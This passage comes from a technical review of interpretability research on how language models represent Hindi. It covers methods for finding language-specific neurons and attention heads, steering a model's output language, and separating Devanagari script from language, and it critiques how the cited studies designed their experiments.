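If Nanda's output also works well in Llama, adaptation has given the head a clearer gender signal. With frozen weights, that improvement must come from the new layers before the head or from the new token vectors. If Llama's output works well in Nanda, the signal was already present in Llama and Nanda's later layers make better use of it. The two changes could also depend on each other, in which case only the value in the last row would be large. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) measures this kind of dependence by keeping the earlier layers of either the base model or the fine-tuned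 model and replacing all the late layers.

A failed transfer into the base model is weak evidence that the head is unimportant. *KV-Cache Patching* reports that transferring a fine-tuned model's processing of the prompt was enough to reproduce conventions and dispositions, but most capabilities required the fine-tuned weights during generation. Hindi agreement may be more like a capability, so the transfer could fail even if the head matters.

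The researcher should patch the whole head before patching a gender direction within it, because a direction found in Llama could miss what adaptation has changed. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar problem. Copying the coordinates under study from a fine-tuned model into its base raised accuracy only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent, while copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered over 90 percent of the fine-tuned model's performance.

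Another test is to copy only a head's attention weights, but this can give a different result from copying its full output. Chhabra and colleagues found that the two patches moved the logit difference in opposite directions for head L8H11 in GPT-2.

### Continued training on English as a control

Even a clear change between Llama and Nanda might not be caused by the Hindi training. Chhabra and colleagues also examined versions of GPT-2 that other developers had trained further on English material. The logit difference on the gift sentences was about 3.6 in the original model, 5.39 in a version trained on instructions, 4.5 in one trained on mathematical papers, and 3.46 in one trained on Wikipedia text. Further training can thus strengthen a circuit by half without adding a language, and the effect depends on the text.

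The researcher therefore needs a second model adapted from the same base model, with the same added layers, tokenizer, number of training tokens and learning rate, but trained further only on English. The Hindi model should be trained on a mixture of Hindi and English. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) reports that leaving English out damaged a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt early in training, and links this to a large shift in the weights. If the Hindi model were trained only on Hindi, some of its circuit changes could come from this damage.

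Repeating Nanda's training on 65 billion Hindi tokens would be expensive, but in the translation study, Llama-2 changed clearly after one billion tokens. Two training runs of that size, both with Llama's original tokenizer, would be enough for a first comparison.

Both further-trained models then go through the same circuit search and the same swaps with the base model, on Hindi gender and English number. If the gender signal grows only in the model trained on Hindi, the Hindi text is the likely cause. If it grows equally in both, the change comes from continued training in general. An English number circuit that weakens only in the Hindi-trained model would suggest that the two languages compete for the same heads. Training each version two or three times, with the text in a different order each time, would show how much the circuits vary by chance.

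## Finding the neurons and heads that carry language identity

A model has to be producing Hindi before it can choose between जाता and जाती. Researchers have searched for the neurons and heads behind the choice of language, and they often call the ones they find "language-specific". The term covers three claims, each of which needs its own experiment.

| Claim about a neuron or head | Experiment | What a positive result leaves open |
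|---|---|---|
| It responds to Hindi | Record its activation on text in several languages | The model may not use it |
| Hindi fails without it | Ablate it and measure the damage to Hindi and to other languages | It may help the model read Hindi without affecting the language of the answer |
| It makes the model answer in Hindi | Raise its activation while the model reads a prompt in another language | The model may normally choose its language in some other way |

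### Measuring which languages a neuron responds to

Most searches for language neurons begin with a score called Language Activation Probability Entropy, or LAPE, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Let *r*<sub>j</sub><sup>k</sup> be the share of tokens in language *k* on which neuron *j* has a positive activation. The researcher divides each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates over all languages and takes the entropy of the result:

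$$p_j^k = \frac{r_j^k}{\sum_m r_j^m}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k p_j^k \log p_j^k$$

LAPE ranges from 0, for a neuron that fires in only one language, to log *n*, for one that fires equally often in all *n* languages. In gated layers like Llama's, a neuron counts as firing when its gate, SiLU(*g*·*x*), is positive, because the full activation is positive about half the time in every language.

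Suppose a neuron fires on 60 percent of Hindi tokens and on 5 percent each of English and Chinese tokens. The rates add to 0.70, so the normalized values are 0.857, 0.071 and 0.071. The entropy is 0.51, well below the maximum of 1.10, so the neuron looks specific to Hindi.

Dividing by the sum hides how often the neuron fires overall. Rates of 0.006, 0.0005 and 0.0005 give the same 0.51, although a neuron with these rates almost never fires. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) therefore discard neurons that are only weakly active in every language. They then assign each remaining neuron to every language in which its firing rate passes a high threshold, so one neuron can be assigned to several languages.

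The rates also depend on the tokenizer. If it splits Devanagari vowel signs into separate tokens, these signs make up a large share of Hindi tokens, and a neuron that responds to them could have a high rate on Hindi without responding to any Hindi word.

### How the comparison languages change the result

Because the entropy depends on which languages are chosen, adding a language can change which neurons count as specific. Suppose the neuron above also fires on 55 percent of Marathi tokens. Adding Marathi raises its entropy from 0.51 to 0.97, out of a new maximum of 1.39. The neuron is probably a Devanagari neuron, which we could not have learned from the original three languages.

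The table compares it with a neuron that fires on 60 percent of Hindi tokens and 5 percent of tokens in every other language. Nepali, which also uses Devanagari, has the same rates as Marathi.

| Languages in the comparison | LAPE of the Hindi neuron | LAPE of the Devanagari neuron | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, English, Chinese | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| The same and Marathi | 0.72 | 0.97 | 1.39 |
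| The same, Marathi and Nepali | 0.91 | 1.29 | 1.61 |

The Hindi neuron's score rises too, because each added language contributes some background firing. Since a LAPE value depends on the set of languages used, researchers rank neurons within one set instead of using a universal cutoff.

Adding only Urdu would make things worse. A neuron that responds to the shared spoken language might fire on 60 percent of Hindi tokens and 55 percent of Urdu tokens, which would give it an entropy of 0.97 in a set of Hindi, Urdu, English and Chinese. A neuron that responds to Devanagari would have an entropy of 0.72. The search would rank the script neuron above the language neuron, so the comparison needs Marathi as well as Urdu.

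### Hindi neurons in a comparison of 21 languages

Gurgurov and colleagues ran LAPE on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two sizes of Aya-Expanse, a multilingual model family from Cohere. They used up to 500 megabytes of web and encyclopedia text per language and selected 1 to 5 percent of neurons.

| Model | Hindi neurons at 1% | Hindi neurons at 5% | English neurons at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 781 | 3,199 | 61 |
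| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 310 | 1,443 | 32 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 459 | 2,063 | 55 |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 498 | 1,899 | 51 |

At the 1 percent setting, Hindi had more neurons in Llama than any other language except Tibetan. The researchers suggest that languages in non-Latin scripts need more dedicated neurons, since Hindi, Tibetan and Chinese had many neurons and shared few with Latin-script languages. But Arabic (400 neurons) and Russian (394) had fewer than Afrikaans (455) and Maltese (617), which use Latin script. At the 5 percent setting, Hindi fell to sixth place, behind Tibetan, Maltese, Afrikaans, Danish and Norwegian.

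Hindi was the only language in the set written in Devanagari and the only one from India, while Danish, Norwegian and Swedish were all included. A neuron that responds to all three of those languages has a higher entropy than one that responds only to Hindi, so fewer neurons are likely to pass a strict threshold for a language with close relatives in the set. Some of Hindi's 781 neurons may have passed only because the set lacked Marathi and Nepali.

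Even within this set, few neurons can belong to one language alone. The counts for the 21 languages in Llama add up to 10,074, but 1 percent of the model's roughly 458,000 neurons is only about 4,600, so the average selected neuron counts towards at least two languages. Swedish and Danish, for instance, share 290 neurons, about three-quarters of each language's total.

The language neurons in Llama were concentrated in layers 17 to 28, peaking at 27 and 28. Using the logit lens, the researchers found that words in the expected output language mostly appeared in layers 25 to 30. This fits the idea that late neurons help to produce text in a particular language. Earlier studies of older models found a second group of language neurons in the first layers, so the location may depend on the model and its training data.

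### Whether a language needs the neurons that respond to it

A neuron's strong response to a language does not establish that the model depends on that neuron. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) tested for this dependence in Llama-2-7B with English, Chinese and Vietnamese. The method works backwards from the model's output, dividing the output score among the neurons that contributed to it. Each neuron's share is called its "relevance". The method then selects neurons whose relevance is concentrated in a few examples of one language. The researchers set these neurons to zero and compared the damage with the effect of zeroing LAPE neurons or the same number of random neurons.

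| Neurons set to zero | English score | Chinese score | Vietnamese score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Vietnamese, chosen by LAPE | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Vietnamese, chosen by CRANE | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Vietnamese control, random | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| Chinese, chosen by LAPE | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| Chinese, chosen by CRANE | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Chinese control, random | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

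The scores are percentages on multiple-choice tests with four options, so guessing gives 25. The Vietnamese score rose slightly after the LAPE neurons for Vietnamese were removed, but the increase is within sampling error for a test of 900 questions.

CRANE found neurons that the model needs for Vietnamese but also for the other languages. Removing them took the Vietnamese score below guessing, while English lost about half of its margin over guessing and Chinese about two-thirds. For Chinese, CRANE did worse than random selection, since removing the neurons it chose lowered the Chinese score by 1.6 points and removing random ones lowered it by 3.1.

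Le and Li measure specificity with an F1 score, which combines the fraction of the original score that the target language loses with a "precision":

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{target}} + \max \Delta_{\text{other}}}$$

Here Δ is the drop in a language's score. Equal damage to two languages gives a precision of 0.5, and CRANE's Vietnamese neurons reach only 0.58. Its Chinese neurons have a combined score of 0.078, compared with 0.153 for the random set.

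#### Comparing whole distributions

Part of LAPE's difficulty may come from reducing each activation to "positive" or "not positive". *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint from September, instead compares the full range of a neuron's activations. If *f*<sub>j</sub><sup>k</sup>(*v*) is the density of activation value *v* in language *k*, the overlap between two languages is the area their curves share:

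$$S_j[k,m] = \int \min\big(f_j^k(v),\, f_j^m(v)\big)\,dv$$

An overlap of 1 means the neuron behaves identically in both languages, and 0 means its activation always distinguishes them. For each neuron, the method splits the languages into two groups, choosing the split that minimizes the highest overlap between any two languages in different groups. If that overlap is below a threshold, the method selects the neuron and assigns it to the smaller group. A neuron can therefore belong to one language or to several.

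The researchers tested seven languages, none of them Hindi. They replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average over the languages outside its group and measured the rise in prediction loss on new text. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the neurons selected for a single language raised the loss in that language by 1.20 nats on average, compared with 0.57 for LAPE neurons. It raised the loss in the other languages by only 0.006 nats. On Wikipedia text, the rise in loss per neuron was 4.9 times as high as with LAPE.

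That ratio depends on the kind of ablation. Setting the same neurons to zero gives a ratio of about 2.4, calculated from the preprint's results, and total damage slightly lower than LAPE's. The reason is clearest in English, where most of the selected neurons have an average activation just below zero. Setting them to zero hardly changes their activation on English text, while replacing it with the average from other languages changes it a lot.

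A larger change could itself cause more damage. To check, the researchers moved random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. The loss rose by only 0.013, so the choice of neurons accounts for nearly all of the effect.

These results also qualify CRANE's finding about LAPE. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activations of Vietnamese LAPE neurons lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on the same Vietnamese test where Le and Li had found no loss in Llama-2. The two studies also used different ablations. LAPE neurons can therefore matter to a language, but low entropy does not guarantee that they do.

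#### Shared neurons in Chinese and a prediction for Hindi

Chinese is the most useful comparison for Hindi. The distribution-based method found only 27 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that separated Chinese from all six other languages, and removing them raised the loss in Chinese by just 0.009 nats. Of the neurons the method associated with Chinese, 93.3 percent were also associated with other languages, most often Japanese. Removing the 232 neurons for Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 nats in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. The preprint attributes the shared neurons to characters used in both writing systems.

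Hindi could show the same pattern. The method might find hundreds of Hindi neurons when it compares Hindi with English, Chinese and Arabic. If Marathi and Nepali were added, it might assign most of those neurons to a Devanagari group instead, leaving a small Hindi set whose removal does little damage. A researcher who tested only that small set would wrongly conclude that Hindi does not depend on specialized neurons.

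A direct test would be to select the neurons twice, once with Marathi and Nepali and once without, and ablate each set on new text in all the languages. If ablating the neurons that changed groups raises the loss about equally in Hindi and Marathi, those neurons carry something the two languages share. Gurgurov and colleagues do not report this ablation for their Hindi neurons, so their counts support only the claim that the neurons respond to Hindi.

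### Making a model answer in Hindi

Raising the activation of Hindi neurons tests whether they can change the language of an answer. Gurgurov and colleagues tried this in all 21 languages with six simple questions, such as "What is your name?" They set the neurons of the question's language to zero. For each neuron *i* of the target language, they added *b*<sub>i</sub>, its average activation on text in that language:

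$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + b_i$$

A German question about how the model was doing could then receive the answer "I'm fine today" in Japanese.

| Intervention on Llama-3.1-8B, 5% setting | Answers in the target language |
|---|---|
| Replace the activations of the target language's neurons | 32.8% |
| Add to the activations of the target language's neurons | 43.3% |
| Replace, and switch off the source language's neurons | 42.8% |
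| Add, and switch off the source language's neurons | 55.4% |

These are averages over all pairs of languages, and success varied widely, so Hindi's rate could be well above or below 55.4 percent. Languages with more training data, including Chinese, Japanese and German, were easier to produce. Each language was the target of only 120 attempts from the other 20 languages, all based on the same six questions.

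The researchers compared several ways of changing the same neurons, but did not report a control that changed randomly chosen neurons. An automatic classifier checked only the language of each answer, so an ungrammatical or irrelevant Hindi sentence would count as a success.

The neurons that switch a model into a language can differ from those whose removal damages that language. In the September preprint, LAPE selected 61 English neurons whose removal raised the English loss by only 0.004 nats. Setting these neurons to their average activations for English, while suppressing the source language's neurons, produced English 97 percent of the time. Suppressing them in English text, while activating another language's neurons, produced the other language only 1 percent of the time. The 61 neurons help to start English output but are not needed to continue it. Hindi neurons may have a similar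 imbalance, which researchers could detect only by testing switches in both directions.

#### Neural FOXP2

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) targeted Hindi and Spanish. Their method, Neural FOXP2, tries to make Hindi the default language of Llama 3 8B when a prompt does not specify a language. They call the units they change "language neurons", but these are features from sparse autoencoders.

The method first gives each feature two scores. One measures how much more active the feature is on Hindi prompts than on English prompts with the same meaning. The other measures how much a small increase in the feature raises

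$$\Delta M = M_{\text{Hindi}} - M_{\text{English}}$$

where *M* is the total probability of a language's tokens, averaged over the first three steps of the answer. Features with a high product of the two scores form the Hindi set. The researchers then use singular value decomposition to find the main directions along which these features change between English and Hindi. During generation, they push the features towards Hindi along those directions and reduce the part associated with English, in a range of low to middle layers.

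| Change to the model | Δ*M* | Language-identification score for Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.55 | 0.12 |
| Ask for an answer in Hindi | −0.23 | 0.36 |
| Change random features | −0.49 | 0.16 |
| Use the method outside the chosen layers | −0.34 | 0.28 |
| Use the Hindi features without the main directions | −0.01 | 0.58 |
| Use the complete method | +0.30 | 0.81 |

The random features are a good control because there are just as many of them. Their small effect makes it unlikely that an arbitrary change of this size would produce Hindi. Steering towards Hindi also raised the Spanish score by only 0.03, so the method did more than turn English off.

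English was still a strong alternative. Two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so a difference of 0.30 means that Hindi tokens had an average probability of at most 0.65. Directly asking for Hindi was a surprisingly weak baseline, raising the language score only to 0.36. A model trained to follow instructions should do much better, which would leave less room for steering to improve the score.

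The evaluation also favours the method, because the researchers chose the features for their effect on Δ*M* and then used Δ*M* to judge the result. The separate language-identification score gives some independent support, but it covers only the start of the answer, usually eight tokens, which may be just three or four Hindi words. The token sets depend partly on script, so Δ*M* can miss romanized Hindi or count Marathi as Hindi.

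#### Gains on other tasks

Changing the output language does not necessarily improve the answers. In the main results of the FOXP2 preprint, steering changed task performance by −0.01, compared with −0.06 for the direct request. These results support the claim that steering changed the language with little loss in task performance, but not the abstract's broader claim of better Hindi in translation, question answering, inference and summarization.

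Gurgurov and colleagues reported modest gains of up to 10 or 20 percent from activating language neurons during translation, question answering, reading comprehension and inference. Activating the target language's own neurons usually helped. Hindi and Urdu had unusually large gains, but activating almost any language's neurons produced them. The researchers suggest that some neurons serve several purposes. Gains that French or Tibetan neurons can also produce are poor evidence for a Hindi-specific mechanism.

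The inference results may have another explanation. In this task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another and chooses among three answers, so guessing would score about 33 percent. Llama-3.1's baseline accuracy was 28.9 percent in Hindi and 13.0 percent in Urdu, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer in the required form. Almost any intervention that made it produce a valid label could raise its accuracy without improving its understanding of either language.

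According to Gurgurov and colleagues, *Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reported little improvement in inference or question answering from replacing the activations of language neurons or fine-tuning those neurons. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute their own better results partly to adding activations instead of replacing them. The two findings are compatible if language neurons affect which language a model uses more than how well it solves a task.

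### Attention heads that matter for one language

The best direct evidence that Hindi depends on particular components concerns attention heads. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, developed a score called LAHIS, short for Language Attention Head Importance Scores. They multiply the output of each head *h* by a number *m*<sub>h</sub>, where 1 leaves the head unchanged and 0 switches it off. For text *x* in language *c*, with prediction loss *L*, the score is

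$$\mathrm{LAHIS}_c(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\left|m_h\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h}\right|\cdot \mathbf{1}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h}<0\right)\right]$$

A negative gradient means that strengthening the head would lower the loss, so the score counts only text on which the head helps. One forward and one backward pass over the text give scores for all heads. Like attribution patching, the score is an estimate, so the researchers also checked it by switching off the heads they selected.

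They took the top 2 percent of heads for each language, about 20 of the 1,024 in Aya-23-8B, and excluded heads that ranked highly in every language. The table gives the effect on Hindi Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so lower is better.

| Model | Intact | Random heads off | Hindi heads off | Rise in loss from Hindi heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 2.89 | 2.92 | 4.08 | 0.34 nats |
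| Mistral-7B | 3.43 | 3.46 | 4.80 | 0.34 nats |

In both models, the Hindi heads did far more damage than the random ones. But the control was not matched for depth, because the random heads could come from any layer while most high-scoring heads were in the lower layers.

#### Damage across languages

Liu and colleagues also switched off each language's heads and measured the damage in every other language. Almost every language suffered most from the loss of its own heads. This is good evidence of some specialization, but a set of heads could meet that standard and still do more damage to another language, as in this invented example:

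| Heads switched off | Rise in Hindi loss | Rise in Marathi loss | Rise in English loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi heads | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Marathi heads | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| English heads | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Each language is most sensitive to disabling its own heads, but disabling the "Hindi" heads harms Marathi more than Hindi. To call heads specific to Hindi, a researcher has to compare the damage that disabling them does to Hindi with the damage it does to other languages, and with the damage that disabling other languages' heads does to Hindi. Liu and colleagues tested ten languages in Aya and seven in Mistral, but Hindi was again the only Indian language and the only one written in Devanagari.

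The selection rule excludes only heads that are important in every language, so a head that matters in nine out of ten languages could still count as a Hindi head.

When the researchers switched off the heads that mattered in all languages, about 1 percent of Aya's heads, the average quality score for summaries fell from 78.5 to 66.2, but the Hindi score fell only from 85.7 to 84.0. Hindi summarization may depend less on these general heads. The score may also be less sensitive in Hindi, since it uses another language model to compare a summary with a reference.

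#### Changing the language with heads

In one experiment, researchers gave Aya a Chinese text describing Alice as a scientist and a Hindi text describing her as a teacher. When they asked in English about her job, it answered "teacher". When they weakened the Hindi heads or strengthened the Chinese ones, it answered "scientist". Across many language pairs, interventions like these raised the model's preference for the intended source by about ten percentage points. Hindi heads may therefore affect which text a model uses, even when the answer is in English.

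Liu and colleagues changed the output language by switching off English heads. Mistral-7B often summarized non-English news articles in English, even though the instructions were in the article's language. Of 100 summaries of Hindi articles, 74 were in Hindi before the intervention and all 100 were afterwards. The quality score rose from 70.2 to 85.6, at least partly because a Hindi summary resembles a Hindi reference more closely than an English one does.

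The researchers did not report the effect of random heads in this experiment. The result also concerns English heads. It indicates that Mistral can write Hindi once English becomes less likely, but does not show whether the Hindi heads cause it to.

Training the strength of the most important heads gave smaller gains. The researchers adjusted about 20 numbers in Mistral using 200 question-answering examples, then tested the model on 800 more. Correct Hindi answers rose from 77 to 119, which is still only 14.9 percent accuracy. Adjusting random heads gave 91 correct answers, so the choice of heads accounts for 28 more.

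Other researchers have proposed "retrieval-transition heads", which they associate with the switch into the language of the answer, but they did not test Hindi.

### The English-Hindi test on Aya-23-8B

*Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* addresses Hindi most directly. The English, Hindi and shared heads described earlier came from its test of 384 heads in Aya-23-8B.

Chance alone could produce such a pattern. At a 5 percent threshold, about 19 of the 384 heads would seem to matter in each language even if none did. If the errors in the two languages were independent, about 18 heads would seem specific to English, 18 to Hindi, and one would seem to matter in both. A list of specialized heads therefore has to be clearly longer than 18 per language to be convincing on its own.

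With 500 questions per language, the test can also detect only fairly large effects. If switching off a head makes 20 correct Hindi answers wrong and 12 wrong answers correct, accuracy falls by 1.6 percentage points, but random changes would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. To pass a Bonferroni correction for 384 heads, the 32 changes would have to split at least 27 to 5, a fall of 4.4 points. Few single heads are likely to have such a large effect, especially when other heads can compensate.

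The model's weights were stored at 4 bits each to save memory, and this rounding may change the small contributions of individual heads. Using GPT-3.5 as the judge adds another source of error. Repeating the test on the highest-ranked heads at full precision, with new questions, would show which effects persist.

The choice of layers may matter even more. Liu and colleagues found most of the important language heads in the lower layers, including in this model, but the English-Hindi test covered only the last 12 of 32 layers, so it may have missed many of the heads that Hindi depends on. A better follow-up would switch off the roughly 20 Hindi heads that LAHIS selects, first together and then one at a time, and compare the effect of each on Hindi, Marathi, Urdu and English text with the effect of switching off other heads in the same layer.

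## Separating script from language

Adding Marathi, which is also written in Devanagari, to a comparison of languages reveals some of the neurons that respond to the script rather than to Hindi. A more direct test is to compare Hindi in Devanagari with romanized Hindi. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83 percent of the Hindi messages were romanized.

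### The same sentence in different scripts

The test needs parallel sentences such as these, which all mean "the girl drinks water":

| Language | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | लड़की पानी पीती है | ladki pani piti hai |
| Urdu | لڑکی پانی پیتی ہے | larki pani piti hai |
| Marathi | मुलगी पाणी पिते | mulgi pani pite |

A language unit should respond to Hindi in either script, while a script unit should respond to any language in its script:

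| Unit | Hindi, Devanagari | Hindi, Latin | Marathi, Devanagari | Marathi, Latin | Urdu, Perso-Arabic | Urdu, Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language unit for Hindi | active | active | inactive | inactive | active | active |
| Devanagari unit | active | inactive | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Latin unit | inactive | active | inactive | active | inactive | active |

The Hindi and Urdu sentences use the same words, so finding a unit for Hindi rather than Urdu would require more formal sentences.

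The design also gives causal predictions. Ablating a language unit should raise the prediction loss on Hindi in both scripts. Ablating a Devanagari unit should raise the loss on Hindi and Marathi in Devanagari but not on romanized text. Patching separates language from script even more clearly. If a head's output from a Devanagari Marathi prompt replaces its output in a run on romanized Hindi, a pure language head should change the answer to romanized Marathi, and a pure script head should change it to Devanagari Hindi.

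For neurons, the Hindi and Marathi cells give two numbers. Let *r* be a neuron's firing rate, with H or M for the language and D or L for the script:

$$\text{script effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{HD}-r_{HL})+(r_{MD}-r_{ML})\big]$$

$$\text{language effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{HD}-r_{MD})+(r_{HL}-r_{ML})\big]$$

A hypothetical neuron with firing rates of 0.60 on HD, 0.05 on HL, 0.55 on MD and 0.05 on ML has a script effect of 0.525 and a language effect of 0.025, so it is a Devanagari neuron. A neuron that detects a single written word is easy to mistake for a Hindi neuron or a Devanagari neuron. For example, one that detects है might fire on 20 percent of Devanagari Hindi tokens and never in the other three conditions, since Marathi uses आहे instead. Its script and language effects would both be 0.10, even though it represents only one word in one spelling.

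#### Romanization by rule

Researchers usually romanize test sentences with software, and the result differs from what people type. *The Invisible Gap* gives *aap kaise hain* as the usual romanization of आप कैसे हैं ("how are you?"). The rules in ICU, a standard text-processing library, produce something closer to *āpa kaisē haiṁ*. That spelling is probably much rarer in a model's training data.

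Romanization can also remove information. Without diacritics, दाल ("lentils") and डाल ("branch") have the same romanized spelling. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) tests for such losses in Bangla by converting romanized text back into the native script, which got 14 to 21 percent of characters wrong. Google's Gemini scored 62.1 when translating the original text, 57.8 with the romanized text and 55.6 with the text converted back. Returning to the native script did not restore performance, so some of the penalty for romanized text may come from lost spelling distinctions. A Hindi study could add sentences converted back from romanized text as another test condition.

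### Which neurons each script selects

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) carried out much of this design in two Llama and two Gemma models. They used ICU to romanize parallel sentences in 11 languages, including Hindi, Urdu and Marathi, once with diacritics and once without. They then used LAPE, the entropy score for language-selective neurons, to choose neurons separately from the native text and each romanized version, and did the same with sparse autoencoder features.

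The neuron sets for native and romanized text typically had a Jaccard overlap below 0.3. Spanish was the exception, as expected, because "romanizing" it removes only a few accents. Almost none of the English neurons were selected for romanized text, so the models did not simply treat it as English. Even removing the diacritics from romanized Hindi changed most of the selected neurons.

| Comparison | Average overlap | Share of each set that also belongs to the other |
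|---|---|---|
| Native and romanized, Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.11 | about 20% |
| Native and romanized, Llama-3-8B | about 0.25 | about 40% |
| Normal and shuffled word order | about 0.60 | about 75% |

The last column assumes that the two sets are equally large. "Nearly disjoint" fits the small model but is less accurate for the larger one, where the two scripts share two-fifths of the neurons. Two random sets, each containing 1 percent of the neurons, would overlap by only 0.005.

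Verma and colleagues argue that poor understanding of romanized text does not explain the low overlap, because the larger models can translate from it. This argument is only partly convincing for Hindi. Llama-3-8B's translations into English scored 0.72 from Devanagari and 0.42 from Latin letters for similarity to a reference translation. The 1B model scored 0.58 and 0.14. Overlap was higher in the 8B model, which understood romanized text better, so limited exposure to romanized text may explain some of the separation. The Russian results support their view more strongly, since Llama-3-8B scored 0.75 from Cyrillic and 0.67 from Latin letters.

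#### What shuffling can show

The small effect of shuffling is evidence that the selected neurons depend little on syntax, but it does not help determine whether they respond to script or to language. Shuffled Hindi contains the same words in the same script, and a reader would still recognize it as Hindi. Shuffling should therefore have little effect on a neuron for either Hindi or Devanagari.

#### How the selection lowers the overlap

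LAPE keeps only the most selective neurons, in this case the 1 percent with the lowest entropy. In a hypothetical model with 100,000 neurons, it would keep 1,000. If 1,500 neurons each respond to a single script, with an entropy of 0.3, and 200 respond to Hindi in any script, with an entropy of 0.8, then LAPE would select only script neurons on native text. On romanized text, every language uses Latin letters, so the script neurons no longer distinguish between languages and the 200 Hindi neurons can qualify. The two selections would share no neurons, even though 200 neurons respond to Hindi equally in both scripts.

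LAPE leaves neurons that respond to many languages out of both selections because their entropy is too high. These neurons could carry the meaning of a sentence in the same way in both scripts, and LAPE would still exclude them.

In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) counted all active features instead of only the selective ones, using Serbian, which people write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters that correspond almost exactly. In five Gemma 3 models, the same sentence in the two scripts activated feature sets with an average overlap of 0.58. The overlap was 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts and about 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in the same script. Changing the script therefore altered the features slightly less than rewording the sentence did.

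The study covers only the features at the last token of each sentence in 30 groups of sentences, and Karne did not test whether the shared features affect the output. Serbian is also an easier case than Hindi because its Latin spelling is standardized and common in edited text. Still, an overlap of 0.58 among all features is compatible with an overlap of 0.11 or 0.25 among the most selective neurons. The same calculation on all active features for Hindi would show how much of the difference comes from the selection and how much from the language.

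### What happens when the selected neurons change

Verma and colleagues also intervened on four groups of neurons. They set activations to zero in the groups from the shuffling experiment. In the groups from the romanization experiment, they replaced each neuron's activation on Hindi text with its average on English text. The table gives Hindi perplexity divided by its value in the intact model, so 1 means no change.

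| Neurons changed | Intervention | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected with normal and shuffled word order | set to zero | 2.79 | 4.35 | 1.11 |
| Selected only with normal word order | set to zero | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Selected in both Devanagari and Latin letters | English average | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| Selected only in Devanagari | English average | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |

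In the two Llama models, changing random neurons gave ratios between 0.95 and 1.06.

According to the paper's abstract, generation is most sensitive to neurons that stay the same when the surface form changes. The appendix narrows this claim to neurons unaffected by shuffling, and reports that neurons unaffected by romanization do not matter for generation. The Llama results in the table support the appendix, because the neurons common to both scripts have little effect. In Gemma-2-2B, however, replacing those neurons more than doubled the perplexity, which fits neither the Llama results nor the appendix's summary.

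"Invariant to surface form" is also a misleading description of the neurons that matter. If Hindi is close to the averages for the small Llama model, about 75 percent of its native-script neurons survive shuffling and about 20 percent survive romanization. At least 55 percent would then survive shuffling but not romanization, so most of the neurons that are invariant to word order would be specific to the script.

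Zeroing these neurons appears to damage spelling. In Llama-3.2-1B, किरायेदारों ("tenants") came out as किरायedarों, with Latin letters in the middle of the word. Changing random neurons sometimes made the model switch script, but only between words.

The effect sizes are hard to interpret because the first two groups and the last two received different interventions. A small effect for the neurons common to both scripts may therefore only mean that their English average is close to their normal value on Hindi. The Gemma controls are also unstable, since zeroing random neurons raised the ratio to 2.56 in one Hindi comparison.

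The third problem is the perplexity measurement. Verma and colleagues explain the ratio of 0.31 by noting that the model often switched to English, which is easier for it to predict. That explanation works only if the measurement includes text that the model generates, because predicting English would raise perplexity on a fixed Hindi text. The absolute values are also unusually high. In English, one intervention on the 1B model multiplied perplexity by 1.50 and raised it by 1,177, which implies a starting value of about 2,400, while a model of this size usually stays below 100 on ordinary English text. Repeating the test on fixed Hindi text in both scripts, with the same ablation for every group, would settle most of these doubts.

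### Five heads that carry the script

Verma and colleagues did not examine attention heads. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov and colleagues did so with 50 pairs of Hindi prompts, each pair giving one sentence in Devanagari and in Latin letters. They patched every head in Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time, at the last token of the prompt. Their measure is the comparison of two token sets described earlier, which they call the script margin:

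$$m = \log\sum_{t\in V_{\text{nat}}} e^{z_t} \;-\; \log\sum_{t\in V_{\text{lat}}} e^{z_t}$$

where *z*<sub>t</sub> is the score of token *t*, *V*<sub>nat</sub> contains the tokens that begin with a Devanagari character, and *V*<sub>lat</sub> those that begin with a Latin one. The effect of a head is the change Δ*m* after patching.

When the researchers inserted Devanagari activations into romanized runs, five heads stood out: L30H20, L30H23, L26H7, L20H18 and L24H1. No head stood out when they inserted romanized activations into Devanagari runs. Those effects are plotted on a scale of only ±0.3, compared with ±2 for the Devanagari insertions.

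They then let the model answer 70 new prompts with up to 60 tokens each:

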